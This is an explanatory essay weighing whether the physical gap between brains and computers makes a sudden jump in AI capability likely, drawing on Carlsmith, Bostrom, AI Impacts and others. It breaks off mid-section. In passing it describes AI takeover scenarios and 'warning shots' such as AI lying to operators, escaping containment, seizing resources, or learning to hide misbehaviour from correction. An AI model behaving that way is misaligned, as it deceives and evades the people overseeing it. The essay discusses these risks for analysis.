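# Does the hardware gap between brains and computers make a sudden jump in AI capability likely?

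## The claim and the ideas it rests on

Human thought runs on brains, and artificial intelligence (AI) runs on digital computers. Brains and computers differ in speed, size, energy supply, memory, reliability, communication and ease of copying. The hardware gap is the set of physical differences that affect what a mind running on either could do. Since at least the 1980s, writers on AI have used the gap to predict what will happen once machines match people.

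The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, makes the argument briefly in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), a report on the danger that AI systems with badly chosen objectives could permanently take power away from humanity. In an early discussion of artificial agents, meaning systems that make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives, he writes that the differences between brains and computers make the "eventual possibility of very dramatic differences in ability especially salient". In a footnote, he gives several figures, including that the clock rate of a computer chip is about ten million times the firing rate of a brain cell. He adds that people can edit and duplicate artificial systems much more easily than brains.

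### What the sentence commits him to

Carlsmith uses "ability" to mean a loose cluster of skills such as planning, learning, communicating, deducing and remembering. He argues that humans are nowhere near a hard limit on any of these, because the human brain has to fit inside a skull and run on about 20 watts. Other possible systems would be free of some or all of the brain's constraints, and he thinks it very likely that such systems could reason and learn much better than people. As evidence, he cites the variation in ability among humans and between species, and the machines that already match or beat people at particular tasks.

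All of this concerns the highest level of ability that a kind of hardware permits, not the level AI has reached at a given time or how fast it improves. Carlsmith expects that people will at some point be able to build agents that rival or exceed them, barring catastrophe, a deliberate choice not to, or some other disruption of science. The passage gives no more specific timing, and "eventual" could describe a rise over a weekend or over a century. Calling a possibility salient means that it deserves attention, but doesn't indicate how likely it is.

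Later in the report, Carlsmith discusses the speed of take-off, the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it. He separates five versions of take-off that people often conflate. One is discontinuous take-off, in which ability rises much faster than past trends would have predicted. His argument relies on none of the five, so his estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe of this kind by 2070 (about 5% in 2021, above 10% by May 2022) does not assume a sudden jump.

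### The stronger claim

A reader could easily move from Carlsmith's sentence to the much stronger claim that the hardware gap makes a sudden jump likely when people first build advanced agents. A sudden jump, or discontinuity, is an advance that puts some measure of progress well above what its earlier trend predicted. Its size is the number of years that the same progress would have taken at the earlier rate. If a score has been rising by ten points a year and a new system adds a hundred at once, the jump equals about ten years of progress.

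The pocket calculator illustrates the intuition behind the stronger claim. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two of the most prominent writers to warn of catastrophe from AI, use the example in *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, a page on the website for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They observe that once people work out how to make computers do a kind of calculation, computers generally soon do it far faster than humans. If the same holds for thinking in general, the first machine with the right software might outpace every human thinker almost from the start.

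The intuition leaves open how the right software arrives. It might arrive complete, in one system, after a long period in which nothing worked. Or it might develop through a series of weaker versions, each a little more capable than the last, so that machines are fast but poor thinkers for years and then fast but mediocre ones. Only the first path contains a discontinuity, even though the hardware and the limit on capability could be the same in both. The physical differences between brains and computers aren't enough reason to expect the first path, so anyone who argues from them to a sudden jump has to give another.

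The distinction matters because the two histories give people different amounts of warning. Carlsmith uses the term "warning shots" for early misbehaviour by systems still weak enough to correct, such as lying to their operators, breaking out of a contained environment or acquiring resources without permission. Researchers would have much more time to study what went wrong, and governments to act on it, if highly capable agents arrived years after the first such incidents rather than months.

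Governments already face a milder form of this problem. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by a team under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, calls it the "evidence dilemma". Policymakers who act early may entrench measures that do not work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed. The report considers it plausible that progress up to 2030 will slow, continue at its present rate or accelerate dramatically. If a sudden jump is likely, the case for acting early is stronger, because tests on systems built before the jump might reveal little about those built after it. If progress is steady, governments can instead watch the trend and tie their rules to levels of ability that they can see approaching.

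Carlsmith argues at some length that gradual progress would not make AI safe. Developers may notice a problem and still fail to solve it. Penalising a system for lying, for instance, may only teach it to avoid the lies that people can detect. More capable systems may also give fewer warnings, because they can better foresee which misbehaviour would get them corrected. Yudkowsky and Soares go further in *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, another page on their site, where they argue that the speed of take-off makes no difference to the outcome. They expect human extinction if anyone builds superintelligent AI, and they see the possibility of a fast take-off as a reason to act soon. A reader can therefore reject the sudden jump and still accept most of what these writers fear, but on a different timetable.

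### Brains, chips and models

The comparison between brains and computers relies on a small technical vocabulary.

A neuron is a nerve cell that collects signals from other cells and, when those signals add up to enough, fires a brief electrical pulse along a fibre called the axon. A synapse is the junction through which one neuron influences another. Synapses vary in strength, and experience changes those strengths, which is a large part of how brains learn. Each neuron is slow compared with electronic components, but a human brain has somewhat under 100 billion of them working at the same time.

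A transistor is a tiny electrical switch, and a modern chip joins billions of them into circuits for logic and arithmetic. A regular electrical beat, called the clock, keeps these circuits in step. Clock speed is the number of beats per second, so a two-gigahertz chip has two billion. A beat is not equivalent to a neuron firing, let alone to a thought, because a neuron does something more complicated than a switch. Scientists have not agreed on how much circuitry it would take to reproduce the process that determines whether a neuron fires.

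Engineers measure computing work in floating-point operations (FLOP), such as one addition or multiplication of numbers with a fractional part. FLOP per second measures throughput, the total work a system does in a second, including work done in parallel. Serial speed is how fast a system completes steps that must follow one another, and high throughput does not guarantee it. For example, a thousand clerks can add up a thousand separate columns of figures in the time one clerk needs for a single column. But if each column starts from the total of the last, the thousand clerks are no faster than one.

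The first *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio et al., 2025) defines a model as a computer program, often based on machine learning, that processes inputs and generates outputs. The leading models are neural networks, mathematical structures that loosely resemble the brain, in which many simple nodes pass numbers to each other. Their parameters, or weights, are the numbers that set the strength of each connection, somewhat as synapses do in the brain. OpenAI's GPT-3, introduced in 2020, has 175 billion parameters.

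Training sets those numbers. A computer runs the network on large amounts of data and repeatedly adjusts the parameters to improve the outputs. Inference is running the finished model to answer a question or carry out a task. More hardware can help with both, because a developer can train a larger model or let a finished one compute for longer before it answers. Letting models compute for longer brought particularly large gains on complex problems in mathematics, software engineering and science in the year before the *International AI Safety Report 2026* came out.

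Carlsmith's definition of an agent requires plans that draw on a model of the world, meaning an internal picture of how things work. A chatbot that answers one question hardly qualifies, but the same program may well qualify once somebody gives it a web browser, a budget and a week-long project.

### Where the argument comes from

The list of differences between brains and computers has changed less over the years than the conclusions writers have drawn from it. Kaj Sotala's *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (2012) sorts the possible advantages of a mind that runs on a computer into four groups: hardware, self-improvement (such a mind might rewrite its own code), co-operation between copies, and freedom from human handicaps such as biased reasoning. The survey covers both AI and "uploads", hypothetical human minds moved onto a computer.

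Of the writers in this line of argument, Sotala comes closest to deriving a jump from hardware. The faster hardware advances, he wrote, "the steeper the takeoff". He also described the risk of a hardware overhang, in which computing power accumulates before anyone has the software to turn it into ability, so that the first digital minds have far more of it than they need. This route to a jump requires software to lag behind hardware. Sotala called it an open question how far digital minds could realise their advantages. He thought it sensible to plan for a take-off within weeks or hours because that case leaves the least time to prepare. But he suspected that the debate had focused on it too much, at the expense of slower routes, over years or decades, that he also considered dangerous.

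The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the list its best-known form in the third chapter of his book *Superintelligence* (2014), in a passage that the research group AI Impacts reproduces as *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*. The passage names ten advantages, five in hardware and five in software. Carlsmith took his figures for speed from the same chapter. Bostrom argues that modest differences in brain volume and wiring between humans and other apes have had enormous consequences, so the far greater changes open to machines will probably have even more profound ones. He granted that in 2014 the brain's total computing power still compared favourably with that of computers, although the best supercomputers had come within the range of plausible estimates for it. He based his confidence on the ultimate limits of hardware, which he put vastly higher for machines than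 for biology. This is again a claim about the ceiling, and he discusses the speed of take-off in a separate chapter.

Yudkowsky and Soares also separate what hardware makes possible from whether AI capability will jump suddenly. On their page about how smart a superintelligence could get, they estimate that minds on existing chips could think 10,000 times faster than people, and say that physics permits far larger factors, perhaps millions or billions. They present these figures as possibilities and don't predict when they will be reached. Their argument for a sudden rise, on another page, rests on thresholds and doesn't use transistor speed. In a lump of uranium, a chain reaction dies out if each neutron produces slightly less than one new neutron on average, and runs away if each produces slightly more. They note that human brains are similar to chimpanzee brains in gross anatomy and three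 or four times larger, yet only humans went to the moon. AI systems that build better AI systems might cross a similar threshold. Yudkowsky and Soares call it "decently likely" that an AI will improve itself to superintelligence at unprecedented speed, but concede that nobody knows where the thresholds are.

The most recent version of the argument is in *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report written mostly at Google DeepMind. It starts from AI at about the level of a median human and examines how it might come to outperform large organisations of experts. Its table of AI's advantages is similar to Sotala's list: faster input and output, faster internal processing, larger working memory, freedom to move between machines, perfect copying and the sharing of experience. According to the report, all of these advantages grow with computing power, so the gap keeps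 widening. The report also includes a possible advantage for the brain, whose analogue computation could in principle use less energy.

Genewein and colleagues think AI is unlikely to level off at or near human intelligence, at least if one counts large collectives of AI systems working together. They are much less confident about the path AI will take. They doubt that the arrival of human-level AI will bring a single step change, and suggest that a series of transformative changes across science and technology may describe the future better, though they do not rule out continued acceleration. In their judgement, nobody can yet reliably forecast how quickly AI will become more capable or where its ceiling lies.

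## How brains and computers differ, property by property

Bostrom's list of advantages, as AI Impacts reproduces it, supplies most of the figures below. They are round numbers, and in several rows the two columns measure rather different things. (10⁹ means a 1 followed by nine zeros, or a billion.)

| Property | Human brain | Digital computer |
|---|---|---|
| Switching rate | About 200 pulses a second at peak | About 2 billion clock beats a second |
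| Signal speed | About 100 m/s | Up to 300,000,000 m/s |
| Largest size for a 10-millisecond round trip | About 0.11 m³ | About 6 × 10¹⁷ m³ |
| Power | About 20 W | About 300 W for one AI chip of 2021; as many chips as the owner can supply |
| Working memory | Four or five items | Several books' worth of text |
| Stored memory | Estimates from 10⁹ bits to 10¹⁵ bytes | Expandable |
| Reliability | Noisy parts; tires in hours, declines over decades | Nearly error-free parts; no fatigue |
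| Input and output | About 10⁹ bits/s into one eye; about 10 bits/s out in behaviour | About 10⁹ bits/s each way on an ordinary fast link |
| Copying | Two or three decades to raise and train an adult | The time it takes to copy a file |
| Editing | Slow and indirect, through learning, drugs or surgery | Direct access to every parameter |

### Speed and size

Carlsmith's factor of ten million is the first row's two billion divided by 200. The 200 is a neuron's peak firing rate, and the average is far lower. Anders Sandberg calculates in *Energetics of the brain and AI* (2016) that if neurons averaged more than about three pulses a second, they would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes.

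Bostrom infers from this that anything a person does in under a second, such as recognising a face, can involve at most about a hundred sequential steps, and perhaps only a few dozen. The brain compensates by doing an enormous number of things in parallel. A processor can perform billions of sequential steps in a second, so it is better suited to the many algorithms that are hard to split into parallel parts.

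Signal speed limits how large a system can be while still working as a single unit. Suppose any two parts must be able to exchange a message and a reply within ten milliseconds. A nerve signal travels at most 120 metres a second, so it covers about 0.6 metres in five milliseconds, and a sphere of that diameter has a volume of 0.11 cubic metres. Bostrom uses the same reasoning to argue that an electronic system could be as big as a dwarf planet. But the skull and the food supply constrain human brains well before signal speed does. The human brain takes up a little over a litre, about a hundredth of the permitted volume, and sperm whales have brains five times as large.

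Larger size has drawbacks for computers too. *Beyond scaling*, a 2026 paper on how brains reorganise as they grow, points out that wiring expands faster than the brain as a whole. It finds a similar problem in transformers, the design behind most leading language models. A standard transformer compares every fragment of a text with every other fragment, so doubling the text's length quadruples the number of comparisons.

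### Power, memory and reliability

The brain runs on about 20 watts, the figure in *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) and most other sources. A 2021 AI chip drew about 300 watts, according to *Brain Efficiency*, an essay by Jacob Cannell on the forum LessWrong. The brain does more work per watt, but its power supply can't be increased. Computers can draw more power in total because the owner of a data centre can add chips for as long as the money and electricity last.

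Human working memory holds four or five items at a time. Bostrom warns against comparing this directly with a computer's memory chips, but he thinks a machine with a larger working memory might immediately grasp relationships that people have to work through step by step. Genewein and colleagues note that current language models can take in several books within seconds.

Estimates of long-term memory differ by a factor of several million. Bostrom cites one of about a billion bits, less than a cheap smartphone holds. *On the molecular basis of enduring memory in neurons* reports an upper bound of roughly 60 terabytes, based on 10¹⁴ synapses storing about five bits each. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026), a paper on the computing capacity of civilisations, uses 1,000 terabytes. The low figure is an estimate of what an adult has stored, while the high ones are estimates of what the synapses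 might hold. Anyone who claims that computers already store more than brains needs to specify which of these they mean.

Computer parts are clearly more reliable than neurons. Neurons are noisy, so a brain may need many of them to represent one bit dependably, and a digital mind could avoid that redundancy. It also would not tire after a few hours. Sotala suggests that an uploaded person could be saved in a rested state and restored whenever fatigue set in. However, a system with reliable transistors can do its arithmetic perfectly and still give wrong answers. Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, mentions that image-recognition networks remained vulnerable to adversarial examples, which are pictures altered slightly to fool them.

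### Input, output, copying and editing

The neuroscientists Zheng and Meister surveyed activities from typing to solving a Rubik's cube and found that people perform them all at about 10 bits a second, where one bit is the information in a fair coin toss. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026), a paper on brain-computer interfaces, explains that this rate includes only information that changes the outcome of the task, such as which key a typist presses but not how hard. Ordinary English is predictable enough that each character carries only about one bit, so a very fast typist who produces ten characters a second transmits about 10 bits a second.

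Input is far faster. Zheng and Meister estimate that each of the six million cone cells in one eye passes on about 270 bits a second, or 1.6 billion bits in total. That is slightly more than a gigabit network link carries. The gap of a hundred million between people and computers is therefore a gap in output. (Language models write much faster than people, though their text also uses only a sliver of what such a link can carry.)

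The plainest difference between brains and computers is in copying. In 2012 Sotala estimated that raising a child in the United States cost $216,000 to $252,000 over 18 years, and the child would need more training before doing skilled work. A copied program needs only hardware to run on, and it starts with everything the original had learned.

Nobody can yet copy a brain of any size. Biologists know the nervous system of the worm *C. elegans* best. It has about 300 neurons, and the first map of its wiring took 15 years. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* describes one of the most advanced simulations of the worm, from 2024, which models 136 of those neurons in detail and reproduces the worm's zigzag crawl. No simulation can yet reproduce its full range of behaviour.

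Engineers can change any number in an AI model, test the result and restore the old version if the change does harm. Sotala imagines a digital mind trying thousands of alterations on copies of itself and discarding the failures. To show how much better code can add to better hardware, he cites a production-planning benchmark on which performance improved by a factor of 43 million between 1988 and 2003. Hardware contributed a factor of about 1,000 and algorithms about 43,000. But he cautions that a mind has to understand its own design well enough to know which changes make sense. Access to billions of parameters does not provide that understanding, so being able to edit a large neural network easily mostly helps with trial and error.

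### From single parts to whole systems

The most striking ratios in the table compare individual parts and are a poor guide to how the whole systems compare. The brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, and Carlsmith thinks neurons most plausibly fire 0.1 to 1 times a second on average. Multiplying the two gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ synaptic events a second across the whole brain. Nvidia's V100, an AI chip that cost about $10,000 in 2020, performs up to 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, and the company's newer chips reach 10¹⁵ or more. If one synaptic event counts as one FLOP, a brain and a single current chip are roughly even, although the ratio for one part is ten million.

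Much of the difference disappears because a single FLOP takes many transistor switches. A recent AI chip has tens of billions of transistors and runs at more than a billion clock cycles per second, which allows roughly 10²⁰ switches per second. The chip performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, so each FLOP uses up to a hundred thousand switches. Cannell estimates that a single synaptic event does the equivalent of one multiplication, or a small handful of operations.

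Adding chips does not recover the factor of ten million as speed. Sotala cites Amdahl's law, under which *n* processors make a program faster by a factor of 1/((1 − *f*) + *f*/*n*) if a fraction *f* of it can run in parallel. When 95% of the work can run in parallel, no number of processors will make the program more than 20 times faster. He thought extra parallel power might act more like a larger working memory, letting a mind follow more trains of thought at once.

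### How much computation would match a brain

One FLOP per synaptic event is an assumption, and other assumptions give very different totals. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) consulted more than 30 experts and used four methods to estimate how much computing power would be enough to perform any cognitive task that a brain can, given the right software.

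Joe Carlsmith relied most on the "mechanistic" method, which adds up the computation needed to imitate the signals that brain cells send each other. He allowed 1 to 100 FLOP for each synaptic event, which gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second. He also allowed up to a million FLOP per second for each of the brain's 10¹¹ neurons to determine whether it fires, which also comes to at most 10¹⁷. Learning adds a lot of uncertainty, but he thought it plausibly fits in the same range. Other kinds of signalling, including some chemical messages, probably add little because they are slower, less precise or less common.

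The "functional" method estimates the brain's computing power by scaling up from a task that computers can already do. An image-recognition network of the time used about 10⁹ FLOP per picture. People can recognise about ten pictures a second, so matching that speed takes 10¹⁰ FLOP per second. Carlsmith then assumed that this task occupies 1% of the visual cortex, or 0.01% to 0.1% of the brain, and that a network as good as a person would need 100 times more computation. This gives 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP per second for the whole brain. Less central guesses widen the range to between 10¹³ and 3 × 10¹⁷, and he calls these inputs "very made-up". Similar calculations based on the retina give anything from 10¹² to 10²⁰.

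Carlsmith used physics to estimate an upper bound. Landauer's principle sets a minimum energy cost for erasing one bit of information, about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. Ordinary computer arithmetic erases bits, so even an ideal computer running on the brain's 20 watts could perform only about 7 × 10²¹ FLOP per second. This limit might not apply to the brain, which may not work through operations that resemble FLOP at all. The last method infers computation from how quickly the brain moves information around. Carlsmith mentions two such estimates, one of 10¹⁴ FLOP per second or less and the other of 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷, but he did not vet them.

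He concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP per second is more likely than not to be enough, and that the chance of needing more than 10²¹ is below 10%. The true minimum could be lower than any of his figures. He compared the problem to counting the bricks in an existing bridge, which shows how many are enough but not the fewest that would work. He also warned that the experts who agreed to talk to him may have leaned towards low numbers. The estimates cover running a finished system, which takes much less computation than creating one. Training one well-known image network took about a billion times as much computation as classifying a single picture with it.

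*Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) still uses Carlsmith's central estimate of 10¹⁵. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* takes 10¹⁶ as its central value, within a range of 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷, and says the question has no standard answer. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* gives a far wider range, 10¹⁵ to 10³⁰, because it is about simulating the brain itself, and the computation required depends on how much biological detail is included. At about 10¹⁵ per chip, Carlsmith's central estimate would take one current chip, the top of his mechanistic range a hundred, and his outer bound a million.

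### What brains do better

Energy efficiency is the brain's clearest advantage. Cannell estimates that a 2021 chip used about 30 times as much power as a brain for similar throughput. The gap is much larger when a computer simulates the brain's biology. *Information thermodynamics* (2024), a review of energy and information in neuroscience, puts the power use of the supercomputer used for one "realistic" brain simulation at about 400,000 watts.

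Part of the reason is that a synapse both stores the strength of a connection and applies it, whereas a conventional chip has to fetch its numbers from a separate memory. *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs* cites figures for one such chip, on which fetching two numbers from memory can take about 64,000 times as much energy as adding them. Brains also use energy to move information. Levy and Calvert (2021) estimate that communication consumes 35 times more energy than computation in the human cortex.

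Differences in memory also weaken the comparison between one brain and one chip. According to Cannell, a single 2021 chip could do arithmetic fast enough to run a brain-sized network at the brain's speed, but had less than a thousandth of the memory needed to hold it. Storing the network would take about 1,000 chips, which together could run 1,000 copies of it at once, but each copy would still think at roughly human speed. Chips have gained memory since then. The calculation also assumes that a capable mind needs as many connections as a brain has, which nobody has shown.

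People also seem to learn from far fewer examples. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero trained on about five million games against itself. A professional who played ten games a day for 30 years would play about 110,000. The comparison somewhat overstates people's advantage, since they start with a brain that evolution has shaped and usually have teachers. AlphaGo Zero could also generate its own games easily. Needing many examples is a bigger handicap in work that nobody can simulate, where each example takes time or money to collect.

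### How close the brain is to physical limits

Eliezer Yudkowsky has estimated that the brain is about a million times less energy-efficient than the thermodynamic limit allows. Cannell argues in his essay that if the brain is that inefficient, hardware could keep improving a million-fold after AI matched the brain. He estimates that this would take about two decades at the ordinary rate of progress, but an AI that designed its own hardware might do it much faster. If the brain is already near the limit, a machine that matches it will have used up most of the available improvement, and take-off would have to be slower.

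Cannell argues that the brain is within about a factor of ten of the energy-efficiency limit for a system of its size. Landauer's minimum is roughly 0.02 electronvolts of energy per bit, but he claims that a reliable bit needs about one. He then models a wire as a row of tiles a nanometre long, each of which uses about one electronvolt to pass the bit along. On this model, the energy that the brain needs for signalling is close to what it uses. He considers the brain's slowness a sensible tradeoff, because a fixed energy supply can support either a large memory with a slow clock or a small memory with a fast one, and a system that learns needs the large memory. By his calculation, a brain running at gigahertz speeds would consume about 10 megawatts and become hotter than the surface of the sun.

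*The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, a reply on the same forum, rejects most of the steps in this argument. A machine can in principle recover most of the energy that represents a bit, so reliable operation need not dissipate more than Landauer's minimum. Moving a bit has no minimum energy requirement, since a hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using energy. Cannell had also allowed about 6,000 electronvolts for one multiplication, on the grounds that synapses use noisy analogue signals, but a digital multiplication of the same precision could in theory use less than 0.32 electronvolts. The reply grants that such devices may prove impractical, but treats this as an engineering limit that future inventors might overcome. Cannell answered that he had meant conventional computers, which lose the energy of each bit as heat, and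 agreed that he should say so more consistently.

A more awkward objection came out of a prize contest that Cannell helped to fund. *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* reports that one winner calculated the heat loss in a commercial coaxial cable at about 0.05 femtojoules per bit per millimetre (a femtojoule is 10⁻¹⁵ joules), far below the tile model's minimum of about 10. Another winner, Steven Byrnes, objected to dividing the wire into tiles, because the voltage along a short wire rises everywhere at once and so there is no chain of bits for the wire to copy. The organiser, a self-described layman who had once given a talk on Cannell's ideas, became much more sceptical of them but still found many of the points about design trade-offs sensible.

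Researchers in the scientific literature disagree just as widely about how close the brain comes to the physical limit on energy efficiency. Levy and Calvert estimate that a neuron's computation uses 10⁸ times the minimum energy physics allows. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020), the physicist also expects neurons to be very far from the limit. *Highly energy-efficient information-handling dynamics of the brain*, a 2026 paper, instead estimates that the brain is 79% efficient, using about 3 watts for computing and communication when the minimum is 2.37. The estimates differ largely because they count different things as necessary. The 2026 paper treats every new stretch of a neuron's electrical waveform as information that the neuron has to erase, which makes the minimum very high, while Levy and Calvert count only the bits that the computation yields.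 The 2026 paper describes its result as a rough reference.

These objections seriously weaken Cannell's claim about physical limits. His narrower claim, that conventional chips have only a factor of 10 to 100 left in energy efficiency, is harder to dismiss. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) puts the energy needed to switch a transistor at about 10,000 times Landauer's minimum, but engineers may never be able to use much of that margin. Even if Cannell is right about chips, developers can still outdo the brain by using more energy than it does, as they already do.

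### Advantages that grow with computing power

The six advantages in Genewein and colleagues' table (input and output, processing, memory, movement between machines, copying and shared experience) all grow as computers improve. More computing power can speed up a single chain of reasoning or run more chains in parallel, which they consider a major advantage even with diminishing returns. Current systems have memorised large parts of the internet. An AI might move to better hardware while running, or spread itself over several computers. Identical systems can pool even the changes that training makes to their parameters, although a system may not learn the effects of its own decisions from a record of someone else's.

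Genewein and colleagues estimate that computation per dollar has grown by a factor of about 1.5 a year for six decades. Over roughly the last ten years, spending on hardware has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year and the efficiency of algorithms by about three. Together these trends multiply effective compute, meaning computing work adjusted for better algorithms, by roughly ten each year. Very little of that growth has come from faster clocks. The two gigahertz that Bostrom quoted in 2014 is still typical, so the ratio of ten million between processor and neuron speeds has hardly changed, even though the gap in throughput has widened enormously.

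### Narrow bandwidth and abstraction

The computer scientist Neil Lawrence thinks slow communication may have helped make people intelligent. In *Living Together* (2017), he defines the "embodiment factor" as computing power divided by communication bandwidth. An ordinary computer, by his estimate, performs about 10¹⁰ FLOP per second and communicates at 10⁹ bits per second, which gives a factor of about 10. For a person, he uses 10¹⁸ FLOP per second, an estimate of what simulating a brain would take, and about 100 bits per second of communication, which gives a factor of about 10¹⁶. He compares people to Formula 1 engines on bicycle tyres, which need extraordinary control because they have so little grip.

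People can share only a tiny fraction of what they think, so each has to maintain their own model of the world and the people in it, and choose carefully what to communicate and when. Lawrence illustrates this with a scene a playwright described to him. A man comes home to find his partner sitting silently on the sofa, and goes to the kitchen to make her favourite hot drink. When she hears the kettle boil, she bursts into tears because she realises he already knows about her mother. Hardly any information has passed between them, and they understand each other only because each has a detailed model of the other.

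Genewein and colleagues cite a later version of the argument, published in 2024, and apply it to AI. On this view, the bottleneck forces people to form layers of abstraction in order to predict, plan and communicate. A machine that can transmit nearly everything has less need to compress, so it may never learn such abstractions, or may learn very different ones.

Lawrence presents the idea as speculation, and his numbers depend heavily on the examples he chose. With Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ FLOP per second and Zheng and Meister's 10 bits, the human factor falls to 10¹⁴. A current AI chip on the same gigabit link would have a factor of about a million rather than 10. The gap is still large, but machines evidently need not have a low factor. Genewein and colleagues observe that models trained on human data can, to some degree, understand and reason with human abstractions, though they leave open whether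 that is enough. AI systems have since proved open conjectures in mathematics, which is hard to do without handling abstractions well. But those systems learned from human mathematics, so their success does not show whether a machine without a bottleneck of its own would have come up with such concepts.

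## What counts as a discontinuity, tested on past technologies

The idea of measuring a jump in years of progress at the earlier rate comes from AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), a study of past technologies last substantially updated in 2020. AI Impacts calls a jump of 10 to 100 years moderate and one of 100 years or more large.

### Measuring a jump in years

If past progress ran in a straight line, the size of a discontinuity is the excess over the trend divided by the yearly gain:

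years = (new level − predicted level) / gain per year

Suppose a measure stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year. The trend predicts 610 today. If a new invention reaches 800, it exceeds the trend by 190 units, which would have taken 95 years at the old pace.

If past progress was exponential, the measure grew by a constant percentage each year. Equal ratios then take equal times, so logarithms replace the plain differences:

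years = log(new level / predicted level) / log(yearly growth factor)

If a measure doubles every ten years and a new invention reaches eight times the predicted level, the invention is three doublings, or 30 years, ahead of the trend.

Both formulas need a trend, and finding one takes judgement. According to AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, researchers chose a curve for each dataset by eye, nearly always a straight line or an exponential, and calculated past progress as the average rate between two endpoints. A jump that only makes up for lost time does not count, so if a field stands still for a century and then makes all of that century's expected progress at once, the discontinuity has size zero. The researchers also judged whether each jump clearly departed from an established trend, and called it "robust" if it did, because a point can lie far from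 a line drawn through sparse or noisy data without being very surprising.

Discontinuities are measured in years of earlier progress, so the same leap counts for less in a field that was already moving fast. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute in AI has recently grown about tenfold a year. At that pace, an overnight thousandfold leap would be a three-year discontinuity. A ten-millionfold leap, equal to the ratio between a chip's clock rate and a neuron's firing rate, would be a seven-year discontinuity. Neither would reach AI Impacts' lowest category, although people living through either would call it sudden.

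### Other meanings of a sudden take-off

That mismatch is one reason to keep discontinuity apart from the other things people mean by a sudden take-off. Carlsmith distinguishes his five versions of take-off as follows:

- A fast take-off takes little calendar time.
- A discontinuous take-off far outpaces the earlier trend.
- A concentrated take-off leaves one actor, possibly an AI system, with far more powerful AI than anyone else has.
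- In an intelligence explosion, AI helps to improve AI, and this feedback drives explosive growth for at least a while.
- In recursive self-improvement, a particular system improves itself and repeatedly uses its new abilities to do so again.

These don't always occur together. If AI capability had been doubling every month for years, another year at that rate would be very fast but continuous. Several companies could make the same jump at once, so that none gained a lead. As Carlsmith points out, feedback loops can also fade, so anyone who predicts an explosion has to explain why this one would not. He gives Bostrom's hardware overhang as an example of a take-off that is fast without any feedback.

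Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, instead divides the classic story into two successive stages. In "sudden emergence", AI systems go from fairly limited to broadly human-level ability in a short period. In "explosive aftermath", ability grows explosively once human-level systems exist. Either could happen without the other. The hardware gap seems more relevant to the aftermath, since speed and copying multiply whatever ability a system already has.

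Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed a test that doesn't require measuring intelligence. He calls a take-off slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Even a slow take-off would be extraordinary, because doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year. At 3% a year, the world economy takes about 23 years to double. The test measures AI's effect on the economy, which could lag well behind its capabilities.

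Only Carlsmith's discontinuous take-off compares progress with its own past, and that comparison is one that older technologies can inform.

### Ten large jumps in 38 trends

AI Impacts examined 38 trends in 21 areas of technology. It found 63 events that put at least one trend ten years or more ahead, and ten of these produced jumps that were both large and robust.

| Event | Measure | Size in years |
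|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Tallest structure | Over 1,000 |
| *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Ship size | About 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached by an artificial object | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of travel across the Atlantic | 351 |
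| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest bridge span | Over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive energy per unit of weight | About 7,000 |
| Intercontinental ballistic missile, 1957 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | About 500 |
| The ceramic YBa₂Cu₃O₇, 1987 | Warmest superconductor | 140 |

*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace 2020) acknowledges that much of its data is unreliable. Katja Grace, one of the study's main authors, would not be surprised if closer work changed one or two entries in the list, but would be surprised if it added or removed more than three.

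Some of the ten are weak evidence about how technology progresses. The Paris Gun let the German army shell Paris from 75 miles away, but it was inaccurate and wore out its barrels quickly. Grace suspects that such a gun had been feasible for some time and that nobody had thought it worth building. If so, the altitude record jumped because someone finally wanted a gun with that range.

The number of jumps also depended heavily on the metric. The 16 trends that tracked a single feature of a product, such as the size of a ship or the firing rate of a gun, averaged 4.6 discontinuities each, while the other 22 averaged 0.7. None of the six trends that tracked how well a product did its main job contained a large jump. Three trends tracked something close to overall value, such as the cost-effectiveness of explosives, and showed no discontinuities, though these were also the hardest to measure.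 So a jump in one property of an AI system, such as how much text it writes per second, would be weak evidence of a jump in what it can get done.

The rate of progress changed sharply at least once in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those a change coincided with a discontinuity. In superconductors, for example, the highest temperature at which any known material lost all electrical resistance rose by 0.41 degrees a year before 1987 and by 5.7 degrees a year afterwards. Grace calls the association a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, people who see a discontinuity in AI should expect further fast progress and not count on the old trend catching up.

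### How the choice of curve changes the answer

The *Great Eastern*, an iron steamship designed by the engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel, had about six times the volume of any other ship afloat. Brunel meant it to carry passengers to the Far East, but the demand never existed, and its owners ran it at a loss before selling it to lay telegraph cable.

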